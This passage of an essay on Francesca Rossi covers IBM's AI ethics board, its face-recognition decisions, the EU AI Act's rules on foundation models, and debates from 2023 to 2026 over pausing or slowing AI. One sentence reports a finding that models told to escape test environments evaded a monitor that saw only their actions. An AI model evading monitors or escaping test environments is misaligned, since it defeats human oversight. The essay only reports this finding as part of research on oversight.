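The evidence of Rossi's influence is much better for the ethics board. Green and Lim (2021) recount in *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* that after joining IBM, Rossi brought together 40 colleagues to explore AI ethics. The group published a paper, *Learning to trust AI systems*, that committed the company to creating an internal ethics board. In its 2020 profile of Rossi, IBM says she "formed" the board.

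These accounts agree, but they are not fully independent, because Green and Lim were summarizing a case study for the World Economic Forum, which works with IBM on several AI projects. Even so, nobody else has an obvious claim to have started the board.

IBM (2024) dates the board's formation to 2019 in its review of the board's first five years. Rossi has co-chaired it since then, first with Christina Montgomery, then the company's chief privacy officer. Montgomery was still co-chair in November 2024, when her title was Chief Privacy & Trust Officer.

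A proposed use of AI passes through these stages:

1. An employee known as a "focal point", who has an official ethics role in the business unit, examines the proposal.
2. The assessment covers the data involved, where and by whom the system will be used, and whether someone could turn it to a harmful secondary purpose.
3. The focal point deals with the risks inside the unit where possible, and otherwise sends the case to the board.
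4. IBM sets safeguards for the project on the basis of the assessment.

Focal points have a lot of influence, because the board may never see a case that the focal points consider manageable. This arrangement is probably unavoidable in a company that had more than 345,000 employees in 2021. IBM also has a network of volunteers who promote ethical practice, but the board and the focal points do most of the reviewing.

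All the board members named in the 2024 review work for IBM. They include a senior researcher, the chief sustainability officer, the manager responsible for data and AI software products, and Docktor, who later joined the Partnership's board. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, oversees the ethics board and is responsible for both technology ethics and the company's objectives on regulation and public policy. The board therefore has no independence from IBM's leadership, though this doesn't make its reviews insincere.

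According to IBM, the board's mission includes "decision-making", which implies that it can reject a project. But the review describes only safeguards and gives no example of a project the board stopped. IBM makes the results of the board's reviews available to all its employees (IBM, 2023), but outsiders can't use them to work out how often the board rejects a project, or whether it ever turns down a profitable contract.

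The board wrote a white paper on the risks of foundation models, the general AI models on which many applications are built. IBM turned the paper into an "AI Risk Atlas" of more than 60 risks and added it to watsonx.governance, software it sells to other companies. Rossi was co-chair of the board at the time, but IBM credits the paper to the board as a whole. Baram reports that Rossi herself worked with a group of other companies to develop a tool for assessing AI bought from outside suppliers.

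The World Economic Forum's biography of Rossi uses the board's new name, the board on Responsible Tech. IBM was still using the old name in November 2024, so the change probably came later.

### Face recognition as a test

In January 2019 IBM released "Diversity in Faces", a research dataset of about a million face images with measurements and other descriptions. A year earlier, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown that commercial face-analysis systems, including IBM's, made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. IBM intended the more varied data to help researchers reduce such errors.

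The images came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site where photographers had published them under licenses that allowed reuse. In March 2019 NBC News reported that people in the pictures had not agreed to this use of their faces, and that removing a photo from the dataset was very difficult. A photographer's license covers copyright but not the consent of the person photographed. Critics also objected that more accurate face recognition would make surveillance more effective, including surveillance of the groups the dataset was meant to help. People from Illinois later sued IBM under the state's biometric privacy law.

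The dataset brought two of IBM's pillars into conflict, because it was meant to improve fairness but compromised privacy. A list of pillars doesn't settle such a conflict, so a review board would have to. It is unclear whether IBM's board had the chance, because IBM gives only the year the board was formed, and the dataset was released in January of that year.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's new chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. He also said IBM opposed the use of such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to sales to the police the same month. IBM's decision went further, but it probably gave up less business, since the other two were among the best-known suppliers.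 IBM could also still build systems for particular uses, because it had ruled out only general-purpose software.

There is no good basis for crediting either decision to Rossi or the ethics board. IBM's 2024 review has a long section on the board's influence but does not mention face recognition, although leaving a market on ethical grounds would have been an obvious achievement to include. Baram's 2021 profile cites discriminatory face recognition as a reason for media scrutiny of AI but does not connect Rossi with IBM's withdrawal. As co-chair, she may well have been consulted. The withdrawal fits her advice to Baram about giving up lawful products that damage trust, but she gave that advice eighteen months after Krishna's letter.

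## AAAI presidency, regulation and the debate on slowing AI, 2020–2026

In January 2020, five months before Krishna's letter on face recognition, IBM published a policy paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc on how governments should regulate AI. They called their approach "precision regulation", in which legal duties depend on the risk of each application and not on the technology itself. A program that screens job applicants would face many more duties than one that recommends films. Hagemann and Leclerc also wanted companies to appoint an official responsible for AI ethics, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and explain and test their riskier systems.

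Rossi did not write the paper, but she may have influenced it indirectly, because the EU expert group she belonged to had recommended risk-based rules in June 2019. The idea was common among policymakers by the time the paper appeared, so there is no good reason to trace IBM's position to her. By 2023, when she was president of AAAI, she was publicly arguing for risk-based rules herself.

### Rules for foundation models

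On 3 October 2023 Rossi told Italy's Chamber of Deputies that the law should tie risk to applications of AI and give each company duties that match its role. The roles she listed were collecting and analyzing data, training foundation models, building specialized models on top of them, supplying the finished system, and using it. Companies that train foundation models would therefore have some duties, but she argued that developers can adequately find and reduce bias only in the specialized models, because their purpose and setting are known.

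For example, a hospital may want a model to use a patient's sex when estimating the risk of a heart attack, but a bank must not let sex affect a loan decision. The developer of a foundation model that could serve both therefore can't simply remove its sensitivity to sex.

Six weeks later, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU's AI Act govern foundation models through codes of conduct rather than detailed legal duties. Many Italian researchers objected. In an open letter of 26 November, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, Giannotti, Pedreschi, Bengio and colleagues (2023) asked the Italian government to support clear rules for these models. They argued that without such rules, small European companies would carry the whole burden of complying with the Act without controlling the models inside their products. A small company can't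 find out what data a large developer used, or prevent the model from making unpredictable errors. The signatories added that voluntary codes had already proved inadequate, because nobody can punish a company for ignoring them.

Some of them knew Rossi's work well. Andrea Loreggia had developed the CP-net distance measures with her, and Raja Chatila had served with her on the EU expert group.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Rossi was mainly right about where to look for bias, but a company that finds bias may not be able to repair it. If a company rents a model over the internet and discovers that its recruitment tool rejects too many women, it can change its instructions to the model, filter the results or find another supplier, but it can't retrain the model or inspect the original data. Open-source models, which Rossi supports, partly solve this because a company can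 retrain a model it holds, but developers often release them without the training data. Her argument was also about bias, while the signatories were worried about reliability and transparency too.

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. Most of its duties depend on use, and companies that supply high-risk systems must check their training data for bias. But the Act also has rules for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. Their developers must:

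- keep technical documentation;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for respecting copyright;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The rules began to apply in August 2025.

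The signatories therefore got binding duties for developers, while suppliers of high-risk systems remained responsible for most of the work on bias, as Rossi had advised. Neither side deserves much credit for this outcome, because the European Parliament had already voted for rules on foundation models in June 2023.

IBM had good commercial reasons to prefer regulation by use. Such regulation places many duties on IBM's customers, who can buy its watsonx.governance software to help meet them. In a 2025 brochure for the software, *Conformità normativa dell'AI*, IBM promises to simplify compliance through automation.

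The strictest rules on foundation models are unlikely to affect IBM's smaller models. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters, like the version of Granite in the SOFAI-LM experiments, would reach the threshold for those rules after about 200 trillion tokens. IBM used about 12 trillion to train a Granite model of that size in 2024. IBM (2024) welcomed the European Parliament's adoption of the Act that March and later signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for foundation models.

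### The 2023 letters

The Future of Life Institute, which had funded Rossi's early work on value alignment, published an open letter on 22 March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter proposed that the laboratories use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. It also called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among those who signed.

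Two weeks later, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI, including Rossi, published a letter of their own. They acknowledged that AI could make errors, give biased advice, threaten privacy and help people with bad intentions. They also expected large benefits in fields such as medicine and education, and asked for more research and wider cooperation. They did not call for a pause or name any circumstances in which developers should stop, but their requests were general enough that a supporter of the pause could have signed both letters.

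Rossi explained her objections in May. Montgomery and Rossi (2023), in *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security*, accepted that the institute meant well but gave several reasons against a pause:

- People already control these systems and have the means to fix them.
- Responsible training can make the systems better.
- Concern about future AI should not lead people to ignore the AI already in use.
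- Companies seemed to be cutting back on ethics work, and a pause on top of that would do more harm.

The point about existing systems is fair, since a biased lending program does damage whether or not anyone trains a larger model. But a pause would not have prevented anyone from fixing such a program. Montgomery and Rossi wrote of a "blanket pause", although the institute wanted to stop only the training of systems beyond GPT-4, so companies could have kept improving everything else. Montgomery and Rossi also offered little support for their claim about control beyond describing IBM's ethics board and governance software. Those might help a company manage a system it has bought, but they don't show that developers could control much more capable ones.

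No leading laboratory announced a pause. Montgomery and Rossi's alternative was regulation by use, together with a national privacy law in the United States.

### The AAAI panel

Two years later, researchers on a panel that Rossi chaired were less confident about control. She had set up the panel in summer 2024 to describe where AI research was heading. She listed her presidential term as 2022–2025 in its report. In *Report on the future of AI research*, Smith (2025) also called her the outgoing president that March, so the biographies that end her term in 2024 are probably wrong.

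Rossi selected 24 researchers, who held monthly calls and met for a day in January 2025. Their report has 17 chapters on subjects such as reasoning, hardware, ethics and geopolitics. Her choice of members partly reflected her own background in constraints, a field in which Eugene Freuder, Alan Mackworth and Christian Bessiere are all well known. But other researchers led most chapters, and AAAI (2025) presented the findings as the panel members' opinions, so they are not a reliable guide to Rossi's own views.

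Vincent Conitzer and Russell chaired the work on ethics and safety. Their chapter warned that researchers lacked the technical and regulatory means to deal with AI's risks. It called current alignment methods "extremely brittle" and questioned whether any of them was the right way to proceed. Rossi had written in 2023 that the solutions were already within people's control, which is hard to reconcile with the chapter.

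The panel also surveyed AAAI's community, and 475 people replied. Seventy-six percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Journalists tended to narrow the question. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentioned only language models, although the question covered every current approach.

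The sample has several limits. About 67 percent of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 percent corporate research. About a fifth were students, and more than half were in North America. People who volunteer for a survey may also differ from those who ignore it.

The number who answered the AGI question may also be much smaller than 475, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on AI with a physical body. Most of the percentages in the ethics chapter are consistent with 160 respondents, about a third of the sample.

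According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77 percent of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, but 70 percent opposed halting AGI research until researchers had full control mechanisms. Most respondents thus shared Rossi's opposition to stopping, though a halt until full control is achieved is much more demanding than a six-month pause.

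AI has improved very quickly since the AAAI report came out in March 2025. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. That figure was about one hour when the report came out. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that it had reached up to 27 hours for public models. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, the best system completed 2.5 percent of projects to a professional standard in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

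AI kept improving after March 2025, contrary to any expectation that it was about to stop. The survey question was about something else, however, and its wording makes the answer difficult to check. Some of the progress came from training models to reason through trial and error and giving them tools, not just from making them larger. Early versions of these methods existed before the survey, so some respondents may have counted them as "current approaches" and others not. The majority's view looks much weaker than it did if these methods count, but recent progress is little evidence either way if "scaling" means only more data and computing power. AI also still fails at more than half of the freelance projects, so it has not yet matched people across most intellectual tasks.

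Almost 62 percent of the survey's respondents thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on logic and explicit rules. That view looks more doubtful now, although nobody has a good way to measure such a share. Models built mainly on learning now solve research problems in mathematics, often with symbolic programs to check their work, which is closer to SOFAI's loop of proposing and checking than to an equal split between learned and symbolic techniques.

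In TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, Russell objected that companies had invested vast sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results. This objection applies whether or not scaling works, and rapid progress makes it more serious.

### The dispute over slowing AI in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a step back in developing the most powerful AI models, including Anthropic's own Mythos, according to La Stampa's *L'allarme delle Big Tech sull'intelligenza artificiale*. He warned that disorderly development carried too many risks. The aim was to give companies enough time to align and protect their models, according to Sky TG24's *L'allarme delle Big Tech sull'IA*. Il Messaggero's *L'appello di Anthropic per 'rallentare sull'IA', Musk e Altman d'accordo* reported that Musk and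 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would revise them over time. Before passing a limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

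The case for such limits is that safety work may need more time than competition allows. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, so each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer to wait. An agreement could remove that pressure. Waiting also makes more sense if a mistake would be irreversible, as it could be with a system that people no longer control. Some evidence suggests that safeguards are falling behind. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models told to escape weak test environments more often evaded a monitor with access only to their actions.

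Rossi spoke about the subject twice that autumn. In an interview with Covato (2026), in *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*, published on 7 October by the Italian magazine Formiche, she said that safety and competitiveness are not opposing forces. She repeated her commercial argument for trustworthy AI, adding that it would matter more than having the most powerful models. Asked which present risks people underestimate, she named:

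- discrimination in employment, credit and health care;
- loss of confidence in people's ability to establish what is true;
- excessive reliance on machines, which can weaken judgment and learning;
- too little preparation of workers for changes to their jobs.

She thought over-reliance was perhaps the most underestimated of these risks. None of them requires superintelligence, and limits on the most advanced models would do little about them, since a bank, for example, can discriminate with an ordinary program.

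On 26 November she went further at an event in Rome held by the news agency Adnkronos. *Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile, ma si può integrare la governance* (Pulcini, 2026) quotes her as saying, "Stopping or slowing a global process is impossible." She said some people might agree to slow down, but others would not. She added that slowing new capabilities assumes they develop separately from governance, and that in her view the two should develop together (reposted from the same story by Zazoom, 2026).

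The reactions to Amodei's appeal and the history of earlier proposals both support her doubts about a worldwide agreement. Donald Trump blamed "negative forces" for wanting to slow AI, according to ANSA's *Nuovo allarme di Anthropic sull'IA*. ANSA also reported that China dismissed the appeal as alarmism, although a Chinese minister called for faster work on controls. Puliafito (2026), in *Tutti i rinvii di un governo globale delle ia*, traced proposals for global AI governance back to a Japanese initiative at a 2016 G7 meeting and blamed political and economic interests for blocking them ever since.

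Still, calling a slowdown "impossible" is too strong. A few laboratories could slow their most advanced work without stopping AI everywhere, and even a short delay might help if they used it well. Rossi herself told Covato that the United States and China share an interest in preventing systems from escaping control and in avoiding large cyberattacks. She thought they could agree on technical standards and testing methods. Standards are easier to accept than limits because they rarely require a country to give up an advantage. But limits would also depend on shared testing methods, so the work she favors could make limits more practical.

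OpenAI's proposal shows how difficult the testing would be. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested measuring models by how well they predict text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Altman and Brockman published their proposal four days after Rossi spoke, so she was not responding to it. They agree with her in one respect, since their limits would tie new capabilities to safeguards. They differ from her in that they would delay new capabilities until safeguards are ready. Rossi wants governance to keep pace, but her published remarks do not explain what developers should do if it doesn't. This is the main weakness in her position, because the people who want a slowdown believe governance is already falling behind.

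Both sides have money at stake. IBM sells governance tools and also profits when more organizations adopt AI. Three days before Rossi's remarks in Rome, Santacroce (2026) argued on IBM's behalf for spreading AI through businesses and public services, in *La sovranità come leva per la competitività dell'Europa*. Talk of AI's dangers could make customers hesitate. But limits on the most powerful models might help IBM, which mostly offers smaller ones. Rossi's claim that trust matters more than power therefore serves IBM's interest more clearly than her opposition to slowing AI does.

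An agreement could reduce the leading laboratories' cost of competing and make it harder for rivals to catch up. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Some critics also suspect companies of exaggerating extreme dangers to make their products seem important and distract from present harms. Conitzer and Russell mentioned this suspicion in the AAAI report, but doubted that a company benefits from telling people that its technology could end humanity.

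Rossi and IBM hold the same view on slowing AI. Covato introduced it to her as the company's long-held position, and she wrote her fullest argument for it, the 2023 article, with another IBM executive. She has defended the position publicly for more than three years, but nothing published shows whether she persuaded IBM to adopt it.
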